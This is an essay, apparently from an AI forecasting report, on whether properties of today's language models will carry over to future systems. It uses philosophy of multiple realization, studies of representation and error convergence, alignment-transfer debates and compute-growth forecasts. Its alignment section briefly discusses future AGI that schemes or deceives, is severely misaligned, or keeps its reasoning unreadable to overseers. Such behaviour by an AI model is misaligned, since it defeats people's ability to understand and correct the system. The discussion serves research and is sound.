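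The argument depends mostly on step 6. Suppose psychologists have established that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. Kim thinks we shouldn't expect the same of Martians whose brains work quite differently, because the regularity holds in humans only as a result of how human brains are wired. A defender of functional kinds could say that pain is a single, more abstract property, that of being in some state that plays the role of pain. Kim replies that if three states play that role, being in one of them is the same as being in the first, the second or the third, so the property is still disjunctive despite the abstract wording.

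Kim concludes that there can be a science of human pain and a science of reptile pain but no general science of pain. He also accepts that species may be too broad a division, since individual brains differ and injury can change them. A science of human psychology is possible only because people happen not to differ too much in the relevant ways. So his advice to classify by structure leaves open how finely to divide, as the structural criterion did for AI systems.

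### Sleeping drugs

Block's second example uses secobarbital and diazepam, two chemically different drugs that both cause sleep. The label "sleep-inducing" guarantees only that shared effect. If a laboratory tests many samples of sleep-inducing substances and finds that every one causes cancer, but all the samples were secobarbital, Kim's reasoning gives it no grounds for expecting diazepam to cause cancer too.

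Block agrees that this would be a weak prediction, but he denies that it would be worthless. Artificially induced sleep might itself be harmful, and things alike in one real respect are a little more likely to be alike in another. He makes the same point about jade, since whatever makes both minerals look like jade probably gives them a few other properties in common.

The disagreement is therefore partly one of degree, and a formula makes it easier to see. Let s be the probability that whatever makes the tested drug carcinogenic is also at work in the new one. Let b be the probability that the new drug is carcinogenic for some other reason if it is not. Then

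P(the new drug is carcinogenic) = s + (1 − s) × b

If b is 10 per cent, the answer is about 12 per cent when s is 2 per cent and 73 per cent when s is 70 per cent. The 12 per cent figure is barely higher than it would be without any testing. Kim's jade argument amounts to setting s at zero.

Testing another thousand samples of secobarbital would leave s unchanged, because the results would be evidence only about secobarbital. But if ten chemically unrelated drugs all caused both sleep and cancer, it would be odd if each did so for a separate reason, so s should rise. The number of different structures in a record can therefore matter more than the number of cases. Kim's jade is a hard case partly because the imagined record contains only one of the two minerals. He could still insist that ten drugs need ten chemical explanations, but someone deciding whether to take an eleventh needs an estimate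 of its cancer risk more than a unified theory.

### Limits on how to build things

Kim's argument is strongest if the things that perform a function are a random assortment. Block thinks they rarely are, because the laws of nature limit the ways of making something that can do a given job. He calls this the Disney Principle. In Walt Disney films, teacups talk and think, but a real teacup has far too little structure to do either.

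Some functions limit the designs that can perform them more than others do. An AND gate, which switches on only when both of its inputs are on, is so simple that one could build it from cats, mice and cheese. Thinking is much more demanding. Block guesses that nothing made entirely of liquid or gas could think, and suggests that there may be only two workable designs for a thinker: one that follows explicit rules, like a conventional computer program, and one that adjusts the connections in a network. Whether or not he is right, if few designs can perform a function, the things that perform it will have more in common than the function itself.

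Selection and design also produce similarities. Pens are made of many different materials, but none that dissolve in ink, because manufacturers would not sell a pen that dissolved. Eyes have evolved more than once, and each time they had to carry light to a sensitive surface without losing the information in it. Few materials are transparent enough for this, which limited how eyes could evolve.

Block's best case comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who studied how animals and people extend what they have learned to new stimuli. If you enjoy an unfamiliar fruit, you will probably try another that looks like it. Shepard found that the probability of treating a new stimulus like the old one falls roughly exponentially with the psychological distance d between them:

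g(d) = e^(−kd)

Here k is a constant that sets how quickly the probability falls. If the probability drops to a half at distance 1, it drops to a quarter at distance 2. The pattern held for pigeons judging colours and for people judging Morse code. Shepard also showed that an engineer would choose this curve, given a few simple assumptions about a creature's needs and surroundings. Block therefore expects the same curve in other evolved creatures, and even in an all-purpose artificial intelligence.

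Other facts about minds do not carry over in this way. In the Second World War, American pilots in unpressurised aircraft felt pain that dentists traced to earlier dental work done without local anaesthetic. Some people who have lost a hand feel it being touched when someone touches their cheek, because the brain areas for hand and cheek are adjacent and one spreads into the other. Neither effect follows from the purpose of pain or touch. Block calls these realization properties, and calls properties like Shepard's curve D properties, for "design" and "Disney".

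We can't always tell the two apart by thinking about what would be useful. Someone fleeing a bear with a sprained ankle would do better not to think about the ankle, even though it seems useful for pain to draw our attention to an injury. Block also concedes that when the laws of nature leave many options open, things designed for the same purpose tend to have shallow similarities, so there is no deep science of pens. Nobody knows how tightly the laws of nature limit the ways a mind can be built, so nobody knows how far wrong Kim is.

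Block concludes that whether a class is a kind depends on the property we want to predict, and is a matter of degree. Donald Davidson had made a related point with another invented word, "emerire", which means an emerald if someone discovers it before 2000 and a sapphire otherwise. If "grue" uses the same date, "all emerires are grue" is a sensible prediction, because the early ones are green emeralds and the later ones are blue sapphires. Since even "grue" projects for the right class, it makes little sense to ask whether a class is projectible without saying for which property.

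### Shapiro's dilemma

Lawrence Shapiro doubted that multiple realization is common. *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences* (Rosenberg 2001) sets out his argument and criticises it. Shapiro argued that if two things perform the same function by means of the same causally important feature, a science of lower-level mechanisms can describe that feature, and the function has only one realization in the respect that matters. If they perform it by different means, they may have nothing in common except the function, in which case the only general statements about them are true by definition, such as that eyes see.

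Ruth Millikan makes a similar distinction in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*. On close inspection, two mechanisms sometimes turn out to work on different principles, and sometimes only to contain different stuff. Only a difference in principle makes an interesting case of multiple realization. For example, some people have larger livers than others, but nobody would conclude that livers work in several ways.

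The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* reports that doubts of this kind have become fashionable. *Multiple realizations, diverse implementations and antireductionism* resists them, arguing that one half of the dilemma is harmless to philosophers who reject reduction and that the other half begs the question. A simpler objection to the dilemma is that two things can work alike in some respects and differently in others. Octopus and vertebrate eyes evolved separately, and both focus an image with a lens, so what we know about focusing in one helps with the other. But vertebrates have a blind spot where the optic nerve passes through the retina, while octopuses have none because their nerve fibres leave from behind it. Whether the two eyes count as one realization or two depends on which of these facts we want to predict.

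Rosenberg objects that natural selection keeps producing new realizations of the same function. Selection favours whatever has the right effects, regardless of the structure behind them, and competition between organisms favours new solutions. "All genes are made of DNA" was a well-supported generalisation until biologists found viruses that use RNA. Rosenberg adds prions, proteins that cause mad cow disease and pass on their shape without any DNA or RNA. Inferring that everything with a hereditary function is made of DNA would have given the right answer in an enormous number of cases, but not for RNA viruses or prions.

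Block and Rosenberg draw nearly opposite lessons from natural selection, but their claims are compatible because selection preserves the effects that matter for survival, whatever means produce them. How similar those means are depends on how many workable ones there are, and no general argument can settle that for every function.

Shapiro thought functional classes were useful even without laws. For example, comparing a vertebrate's camera-like eye with an insect's compound eye helps a biologist find out which features of each matter for seeing. Rosenberg complains that scientists could then use functional classes only to raise questions, never to explain anything. That is a serious loss for Fodor, who wanted explanations, but it matters less for prediction, because such comparisons can show which features are likely to recur.

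### Common descent

Millikan argues that members of a class can also resemble one another because of their history. A chemist can measure the boiling point of one pure sample of diethyl ether and know it for all the others, because every sample has the same molecular structure. Millikan calls such classes eternal kinds, because where or when a sample exists makes no difference. A zoologist can likewise count the chromosomes of a few frogs and know the number for the species, but the frogs are alike because they inherited copies of the same genes. They form a historical kind, whose members resemble each other because they are copies of one another or of the same models, or because the same continuing surroundings shaped them.

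Ruth Millikan's best example is a car, the 1969 Plymouth Valiant. The factory built every Valiant from the same plan, with similar machines and similarly trained workers. The cars therefore had the same size piston rings and the same shape door handles, and they also aged alike. The fenders tended to rust away while the rest of the body lasted, and the ball joints wore out early, but the engine was unlikely to burn oil before 100,000 miles. Weak fenders don't help a car carry passengers, yet a buyer could have predicted them in an unseen Valiant, though not in another company's car that was just as fast and roomy.

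This suggests a third criterion, common descent, under which things belong to the same kind if they are copies of one another or of a common model. It can classify things differently from both the structural and functional criteria. Two devices can arrive at the same structure independently, and a line of copies can gradually change its structure. Because copying is imperfect, generalizations about kinds defined by descent also have exceptions, such as Manx cats that lack tails.

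Resemblance also fades with distance. Suppose that each round of copying preserves a feature 95 per cent of the time and that a lost feature never returns. The feature then has about a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) of surviving ten rounds and about a 36 per cent chance of surviving twenty. Features last longer if selection protects them and may disappear sooner if nobody cares about them.

Millikan uses the idea to reject a single science of all minds. She argues that humans, Martians and robots would each need a separate psychology, unless the robots' designers had copied human or Martian principles. David Papineau and Graham Macdonald had suggested that selection explains why different mechanisms produce the same result. Millikan agrees, and gives the example of fish, penguins, alligators and otters, which swim with very similar motions but have different bones and muscles. But she points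 out that selection explains only the shared motion, and gives us no reason to expect the four animals to be alike in anything else.

### Homology and analogy

Biologists classify features by ancestry and by function. Homologous features are inherited from a common ancestor, while analogous features serve the same function but arose separately. The wings of two moth species are homologous, while those of moths and eagles are analogous, because the last common ancestor of moths and eagles had no wings. Godman (2014), in *The Special Science Dilemma and How Culture Solves It*, argues that homologous features support far more predictions than analogous ones. What we learn about one moth's wings will probably be true of other moths' wings, but seldom of eagles' wings.

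Godman's standard for a useful kind comes from John Stuart Mill. "Horse" is a real kind because horses share a great many properties, including ones nobody has yet discovered. White horses have nothing in common beyond their whiteness and what all horses share, so "white horse" is not a real kind. Godman thinks a class defined by a selected function is closer to "white horse". For example, vision researchers learn little from the fact that all eyes respond to light, because eyes are defined by that function.

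This seems too harsh as a general rule. If Block is right about Shepard's curve, some functions do lead to surprising shared properties. But Godman is right that we need a separate reason to expect each one, whereas common descent gives us a reason to expect many similarities before we know what they are.

A class that reaches further back covers more cases, but we can say less about each of them. All primates share some features, but lemurs share many more with one another. Similarly, the branches of Buddhism have a few commitments in common, while a single tradition such as Soto Zen supports more detailed predictions about fewer people.

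Descent also becomes a weaker guide when the mechanism changes. In most four-limbed animals, the spaces between the digits form when cells there die, but in salamanders and newts they form because the digits and the tissue between them grow at different rates. Marc Ereshefsky cites this as one inherited feature produced by two mechanisms. Godman replies that the animals' limbs have fewer features in common because the mechanism was replaced, so they are a poor example of a kind that supports many predictions despite having diverse mechanisms.

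Godman finds better examples in culture. People in north-east Brazil recognise a folk illness called *peito aberto*, or "open chest", which a healer diagnoses by measuring a string against the patient's forearm and then looping it around the chest. People pass on this knowledge through talk, stories, gestures, written texts and the healers' own instruments. These media have almost nothing in common physically, but an anthropologist who learns the diagnosis from a story can predict what a healer will do, because people copied the content and not its physical form. Common descent therefore supports predictions about whatever was copied, whether that is a mechanism with its quirks or only information, which we can expect to find in very different things.

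### Required and accompanying properties

These arguments conflict less once we ask which property someone wants to predict. A property is **required** for a function F under stated conditions if nothing could perform F under those conditions without it. It merely **accompanies** F if the cases seen so far have it but something else could perform F without it.

Some requirements follow from the definition of the function and tell us nothing new. Others follow from the laws of nature, and we may have to discover them. An accompanying property can also be common for a good reason, because designers or natural selection keep arriving at it. Eyes provide an example of each:

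| Property | Status | Reason to expect it in an eye that evolved separately |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to light | Required by definition | Otherwise we wouldn't call it an eye |
| Lets light through to sensitive cells | Required by the laws of nature | Light has to reach the cells with its information intact |
| Has a lens | Accompanying, but favoured by selection | A lens gives a bright, sharp image, although the nautilus manages with a pinhole |
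| Has a blind spot | Accompanying | None, unless it shares the vertebrate layout |

Properties that the function requires carry over to every new member of the class, whatever its structure, so Fodor's confidence in functional kinds is justified for them. Kim's argument is strongest for properties that only accompany the function, when all the observed members share one structure and nothing else links them to the new case. Block is right that selection and design can make an accompanying property likely without making it necessary. Millikan's example of Valiant cars shows that even a useless accompanying property can be predictable if the members have a common origin.

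It is hard to tell whether a function requires a property or the property merely accompanies it. A single counterexample can show that the property isn't required, as the nautilus eye does by forming images without a lens. Thousands of positive cases can't show that a property is required if they all descend from the same ancestor, because inheritance would explain them equally well. Cases that arose independently are better evidence. Functions also differ in how much they require. An organ that only has to distinguish light from dark needs very little, while one that has to form a sharp image must also control the direction from which light reaches each cell. A class defined by a more demanding function therefore supports more predictions, because its members must have more properties in common.

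None of these philosophers wrote about forecasting AI, so applying their arguments to systems A to D extends their work. System A, the larger transformer, shares both structure and descent with today's models, so even accompanying properties such as their typical mistakes may carry over, although the change of scale could alter some of them. System B has the same architecture but is trained mostly on rewards, which select for success however it is achieved. We should expect it to keep whatever its training rewards and be less sure about the rest. System C is not a transformer but learns to predict text, so it may acquire much of the same information in a different form. It cannot acquire quirks that come from the transformer's attention mechanism in this way. System D's shared task horizon supports predictions only about what that horizon requires. If D completes half of all ten-hour tasks,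 for example, it must have some way of carrying results from the early steps to the later ones. It need not make the same kinds of mistake as a transformer, nor must its successors improve at the same rate. D might still resemble transformers in these respects if its developers trained it on the same text or on transformers' answers, and only tests across architectures can show how far such resemblances go.

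## Do systems with equal capability but different structure behave alike?

System D might resemble today's transformers in more than its task horizon. Researchers have compared how existing models arrange information internally, which mechanisms they use to process it, and which mistakes they make, and found a good deal of similarity in all three. But most of these models learned from much the same text, so it is hard to tell whether they are alike because they are capable, as D would be, or because of their shared training data.

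### Internal representations

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and tends to give similar inputs similar numbers. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on the same statistical model of the world, even if their architecture, training objective and data differ.

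The raw numbers of two networks aren't comparable, so Huh and colleagues compared neighbours. They took pictures with captions and gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each item, they listed the k others that the model placed nearest to it, and then measured how much the two models' lists overlapped:

score = (1/n) × Σ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

Here n is the number of captioned pictures, and A(i) and B(i) are the two lists for item i. If k is 10 and the lists have two entries in common, item i scores 0.2.

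Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and training sets. The models that did well on a range of tests were more like one another than the weak ones were. Better language models also matched vision models more closely, although they had learned only from text. But the best match between a language model and a vision model scored only about 0.16 out of 1, which means they shared about 1.6 of every ten nearest neighbours. Two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average for k neighbours and n pictures, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours and 1,024 pictures. The best match was therefore far above chance but far from full agreement, and the researchers leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

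Huh and colleagues' main explanation for the trend would apply to D as well. The more tasks a system must do, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them, so such systems have less room to differ. This resembles Block's argument that few designs can perform a demanding function. Huh and colleagues limit their explanation to general-purpose systems, since a narrow system can rely on shortcuts. They suggest that the trend also arises because AI researchers often aim for human-like systems and favour designs that suit existing chips.

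Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways for similarity scores to rise without any real convergence. Wider networks describe each input with more numbers, which inflates some scores even for unrelated models. Deeper networks have more layers, and because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, a deeper network has more chances of a lucky match. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that captions no longer belonged to their pictures, recalculated the score many times, and found the threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

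(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below τ. An observed score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models. One widely used measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities between inputs. Its correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that better models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are.

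This conclusion is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the best match among many layers can itself remove a trend, so whether the whole pattern converges remains open. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares language models with one another and, contrary to Gröger and colleagues, finds strong agreement on the overall pattern and weaker agreement on neighbours. Both findings may be right, since language models have more in common with one another than with vision models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, find that the original trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative, but that language and vision models still match each other much less well than models of the same type do.

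Training data clearly explain part of the similarity. CLIP models, which were trained on images with captions, matched language models better than other vision models did, but matched them less well after further training on image labels. It is harder to show that capability has its own effect, because better language models are usually also larger and trained on more text.

Shared architecture may also contribute to the similarity between models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA score of 0.864 between language models with random, untrained weights and 0.612 between trained ones. Untrained models have no knowledge or ability in common, so their similarity must come from their architecture or from the measure. CKA is one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found unreliable. The language and vision models they compared were all transformers, so their results can't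 rule out an effect of architecture.

Even if two systems closely matched in which requests they represent as similar, they could respond to those requests quite differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports that the similarity between models is concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the model produces an answer, and is strongest on hard problems that the models get wrong. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, argues that we need to know how a system uses a representation before we can say what the representation stands for.

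### Features and circuits

Mamba is a language model that uses a state-space architecture instead of attention. It processes text in order and updates a fixed-size summary (the state) rather than accessing every earlier token. It is therefore a small, real example of system C, with a different architecture from transformers but the same training objective as most of them.

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compares a 130-million-parameter Mamba model with Pythia, a 160-million-parameter transformer. Both models were trained on the same dataset, the Pile, and use the same tokenizer. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. A feature might be active only on a certain punctuation mark, or on a broader theme. They ran a million tokens through both models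 and matched each Pythia feature with the Mamba feature whose activity followed it most closely.

| Pythia's features compared with those of | Average correlation of the best matches |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Another Pythia with a different random start | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia, using a second set of autoencoders | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture therefore lowered the matching score by only 0.02 more than retraining the same transformer from a different random start. The comparison slightly favours Mamba, which has 24 layers to Pythia's 12 and so offers twice as many features to match. More than 30 per cent of Pythia's features had a Mamba counterpart with a correlation above 0.95, but very high correlations were mostly between features for single tokens, such as a prefix or a digit. Features for more complex themes usually matched less closely, in both Mamba and the second Pythia.

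Wang and colleagues also traced how each model continues a repeated phrase. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later has "Ada" again, a model should predict "Lovelace". In a transformer, one attention component attaches to each word a record of the word before it. When "Ada" appears again, a second component locates the word whose record contains "Ada", which is "Lovelace", and copies it.

Mamba has no attention components, so Wang and colleagues replaced some of its internal values with values from an altered text and checked which replacements spoiled the prediction. They found that a step in Mamba's seventeenth layer combines neighbouring words and stores the pair in the state, from which the model later retrieves it. The model stores the pair one word late, and the researchers don't know why. Both models thus link each word to the one before it and retrieve the pair later, but they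 use different parts to do so.

Any system that predicts text well needs some way to reuse phrases it has already seen, so the phrase-copying mechanism may be close to a requirement of the task. The one-word delay looks more like a quirk of Mamba's design, and a forecaster who had studied only transformers would have had no reason to predict it.

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026), a later study that also compares Mamba's circuits with a transformer's, is less encouraging. It reports a similarity of 0.78 in their activity but only 0.23 in their function, and that just 5 per cent of features are transferable between the two. Wang and colleagues measured when features are active, but measured their effect on the output only for the one circuit. Both studies can be right, because features that respond to the same words may play different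 roles in each model.

Wang and colleagues' models had the same training text and about the same, very modest, capability, so their design separates the effects of architecture from those of data, but not the effects of data from those of capability. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) has the same limitation. It reports that a transformer, a Mamba and an RWKV (a modern recurrent network), trained on the same web text with six random starts each, went through the same phases of behaviour during training. This finding supports the idea that C would learn much of what transformers learn from text, but provides little evidence about D, which has a different objective and might have different data.

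### Shared mistakes

Agreement between two models is more informative when both are wrong, because being capable doesn't require any particular mistake. When both are right, they may agree only because both know the answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that were both wrong had chosen the same wrong answer, using 349 models from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face and 71 from Helm, a leaderboard at Stanford. On Hugging Face, such pairs agreed 42 per cent of the time, whereas random guessing among the wrong answers would have produced 13 per cent agreement. On Helm, the figures were 60 and 33 per cent.

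The researchers then estimated how agreement depends on what two models have in common. On the Hugging Face data, two models of average accuracy with different makers and different architectures agree on about 0.40 of their shared errors. Having both the same maker and the same architecture raises this to about 0.54. High accuracy can have just as large an effect. For two models that share neither but are both two standard deviations more accurate than average, the estimate (leaving other factors such as size aside) is

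0.398 + 2 × 0.014 + 2 × 0.013 + 4 × 0.023 = 0.544

Comparing models with different architectures is a weak test of whether structure matters, because nearly all the models compared are versions of the transformer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared each of 130 models only with similarly accurate ones from other developers, and also found that errors become more similar as capability rises. Its preliminary analysis suggests that switching to an architecture like Mamba may not be enough to make errors more diverse.

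Common descent explains some of the agreement. When two of Meta's Llama models, one based on the other, were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97 per cent of the time. A Google model and one from Writer agreed on 99.87 per cent of their shared errors, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them. If companies train models on the answers of other companies' models, the models may look independent to outsiders despite having a common origin.

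The test questions can also create agreement between models. If the answer key is wrong, capable models will all choose the right answer, and the study will count this as a shared error. Suppose that the key is wrong for 3 questions in 100. If two weak models both fail the same 40 questions, the key explains 3 of those 40 failures. If two strong models both fail the same 8, it explains 3 of the 8. Strong models would then seem to make more similar mistakes even if they had no weaknesses in common. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, and a majority vote of 15 models was right less often (84 per cent) than the best single model (91 per cent).

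Forecasting questions about real events avoid the tempting answer options that can lead different models to the same mistake. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, since an event nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The size of that effect depends on the questions, so a fair comparison would need people to answer the same questions as the models.

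Shared training data seem to explain the specific mistakes that models have in common better than shared capability does. Models trained on many of the same websites can all learn a false claim that those sites repeat, whereas being good at law doesn't require a model to misread a particular statute. Capability may still play a part, because better models make fewer careless errors, and their remaining errors are on questions that would mislead almost anyone. Kim and colleagues can't separate these explanations, since the most accurate models were probably also trained on the largest and most similar collections of text.

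A study that could separate them would need systems of equal capability with different architectures and unrelated training data. None of these comparisons has all three:

| Comparison | Architecture | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia and Mamba | Different | Same |
| Language and vision models | Mostly the same | Largely different |
| Models from different companies | Mostly the same | Overlapping, but undisclosed |
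| Transformers and system D | Different | Possibly different |

### Do findings about alignment apply to later systems?

AI safety researchers use "alignment" to mean whether a system's goals and behaviour fit what people intend, rather than whether representations match. They study it mostly in language models and disagree on what this can teach them about more capable systems.

The case for studying present methods goes back to alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 2016 essay *Prosaic AI alignment*. AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?* describes "prosaic" AGI as AGI built by scaling up existing techniques, without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. Christiano argued that AGI might arrive this way, that nobody would know how to align it if it did, and that building it would not necessarily teach us how. Researchers therefore shouldn't wait to see what advanced AI looks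 like, because current systems may be early versions of it. They can also test their proposals on current systems, which they can't do with a design that nobody has invented.

This is a good reason to do the research even if prosaic AGI is fairly unlikely, but it doesn't mean the results would hold for another kind of AGI. Christiano's argument covers systems A and B and perhaps C, but by definition it doesn't cover D if D's architecture and objective are based on a new idea about intelligence.

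Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, doubted that results would carry over automatically even within the prosaic case. *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (Steinhardt, 2022) starts from the physicist Philip Anderson's essay "More Is Different", which argues that a change in quantity can produce unexpected new phenomena. For example, uranium starts a chain reaction only when there is enough of it in one place. Steinhardt expected AI systems to acquire abilities that nobody had intended, simply because developers made them larger. System A could therefore behave in unexpected ways, even though it is the easiest case under a structural criterion.

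A companion essay published a few weeks later, *Empirical Findings Generalize Surprisingly Far*, argues that many experimental results nevertheless survive such changes. For instance, Steinhardt cites adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a network misclassifies them. Researchers discovered these in 2013 and kept finding them in much larger and better networks. The two essays are compatible because a weakness that comes from how networks learn persists even if a new ability breaks the trend in a score. But deciding how far a finding extends requires working out what it depends on, and Steinhardt's examples mostly come from networks trained by similar methods.

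Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn as the brain does, thinks the next change in AI will be so large that most findings about motives will no longer hold. He expects superintelligence to come from "brain-like AGI", a very different kind of system from language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* he estimates that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance assume a smooth path from language models to superintelligence. He writes that many of them accept that the methods might change, but answer every other question about the future as if they won't.

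The difference matters for motives because it affects where a system's behaviour comes from. A language model learns to predict what people write, and when it runs, those predictions directly become its output. If people in the training text usually answer politely, the model tends to answer politely too. People instead act on what they want, and innate drives shape what they learn to want, so a person can predict what a con man will say without being inclined to say it. A brain-like AI would likewise learn how people behave and use that knowledge to pursue whatever its reward function had taught it to value.

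In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) accepts the mostly pleasant behaviour of Anthropic's Claude as evidence about current language models, but not about later, brain-like learners. He expects those systems to be severely misaligned unless someone makes a conceptual breakthrough. People are brain-like learners too, and many of them are kind, but Byrnes attributes this to social drives that evolution built into us. He argues that nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that would produce such drives.

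Others doubt that brains and current networks differ so much. A reader's comment on *foom and doom 1* cites the researcher Beren Millidge, who has written that machine-learning models have already revealed much about how the cortex works. If so, a brain-like system might be closer to system B than to D. Developers might also build new systems around language models, and these systems could keep some of those models' behavior. Byrnes's prediction depends on a type of AI that nobody has built yet, so no experiment can test it directly.

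Part of his argument already applies to existing systems. He notes that many of the reasons for feeling good about language models have weakened over time. If imitation explains why language models mostly behave well, it explains less of their behaviour as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards results however a model reaches them. Even among transformers, then, findings would transfer to varying degrees.

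*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* argues most strongly against transfer. It says that an AGI's thinking need not work like a language model's or have the same limitations. It bases its case for concern on humans instead, who pursue goals across many fields and can plot and deceive. This makes humans the reference class in place of language models. Humans may be a better guide to general intelligence, but they are a single species with one kind of brain, and Jaegwon Kim's objection to projecting pain from humans to Martians also applies to projecting scheming from humans to AGI.

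*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* describes a related view that general intelligence is all or nothing. On this view, a system that has it would work in qualitatively different ways, break safety guarantees that were not robust, and undermine earlier attempts to interpret it. Even system A could then leave the class at some size. Task horizons have grown steadily with no sign of such a jump, but this doesn't refute the view, because its defenders don't regard any system measured so far as generally intelligent.

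### A correct forecast about the wrong properties

These disputes matter most for D. Suppose D has a task horizon of 10 hours, as the trend predicted, and its successors also stay on the trend. The capability forecast would have succeeded completely, but we still wouldn't know whether D has motives like those of transformers.

D's developer could have trained it on human writing and the answers of existing models, or by having it act in simulated workplaces with a reward for finished work. Suppose that either version would complete half of all 10-hour tasks, and that researchers have found that language models refuse a certain kind of harmful request 98 per cent of the time. The version trained on text may have copied this habit, but the version trained in simulated workplaces had no opportunity to. Its high task horizon is no evidence that it developed the habit independently, because METR's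 tasks reward finishing the work and don't test whether a system would refuse.

The same applies to legibility, or how well people can understand what a system is doing. Researchers can read the written reasoning of today's models, though it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. D also has to carry early results forward, but it could store them as numbers that people cannot interpret. Findings about written reasoning would then not apply to D.

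| Finding about today's reasoning models | Does a 10-hour horizon require it? | What could carry it over to D |
|---|---|---|
| They keep track of earlier results | Yes | The task itself |
| They make certain factual mistakes | No | The same training text |
| They usually refuse certain requests | No | Copied behaviour, or separate training with the same effect |
| They write out their reasoning in words | No | A deliberate choice by the developer |

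Research methods may transfer better than research results. Wang and colleagues could not reuse Pythia's autoencoders on Mamba, but they could train new ones that found interpretable features. When they compared individual neurons, they found almost no similarity between the two models. Researchers whose tools relied on individual neurons would have had to start again, even though both models predict text and were trained on the same data. With D, researchers would not know which tools still worked until they had access to its internals.

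## Does compute growth explain the trend, and what does that imply for the choice?

Task horizons have kept growing while developers changed how they build systems, so the cause may lie partly outside the systems themselves. Computing power is the obvious candidate, because companies have used exponentially more of it with each generation of models. If compute drives the trend, a forecaster can ask whether compute will keep growing without first deciding which future systems resemble today's.

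### From compute to task horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn this idea into a model with two equations. The first makes the horizon depend on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the 50 per cent horizon, C is training compute, and A is a multiplier for better algorithms. If new algorithms let a developer get the same result with a third of the compute, A triples. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a horizon.

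The second equation, which economists also use for research in general, describes where better algorithms come from:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which A rises. E is experimental compute, which researchers use to try out ideas. The constant λ measures how much extra experimental compute helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as A rises.

The main result follows in three steps, where "growth" means the rate of change of a quantity's logarithm:

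1. Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth of A adjusts until the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast. At that point, growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.
2. Suppose that 1 per cent more effective compute always lengthens the horizon by about γ per cent, which makes F a power law. Then growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A).
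3. If developers keep dividing compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, C and E both grow as fast as total research compute. So growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute.

Since γ, λ and β are constants, the horizon's growth is proportional to the growth of compute. Whitfill and colleagues justify the power law in step 2 by noting that horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model can happen only if γ stayed constant. They acknowledge that γ might change after 2025.

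### What happens if compute growth halves?

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. The multiplier in step 3 is then 0.454 × (1 + 0.95), or about 0.885. If a developer's compute quadruples every year, it doubles every 6 months, and the horizon should double every 6/0.885 ≈ 6.8 months. This is close to the seven-month doubling time in METR's original record.

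Halving the growth rate means compute doubles every 12 months instead of every 6. The last column below shows how long the horizon would take to rise from 10 hours to a working month of 167 hours, about four doublings.

| Growth of compute | Doubling time of the horizon | From 10 hours to one month |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | 6.8 months | 2.3 years |
| Twofold a year | 13.6 months | 4.6 years |
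| 1.4-fold a year | 27 months | 9.2 years |

If compute stopped growing, the horizon's growth rate would fall towards zero. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms, but each percentage gain would take longer than the last.

The second equation has no term for research labour, because Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute is the bottleneck. They assume this partly to keep the mathematics simple, and they point out that it rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster without extra hardware.

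An appendix adds labour to the equation and gives it about two thirds of the weight in research. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff has grown only 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than its compute. The result might be very different if AI systems did the research, since labour could then grow much faster.

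### A test on two families of models

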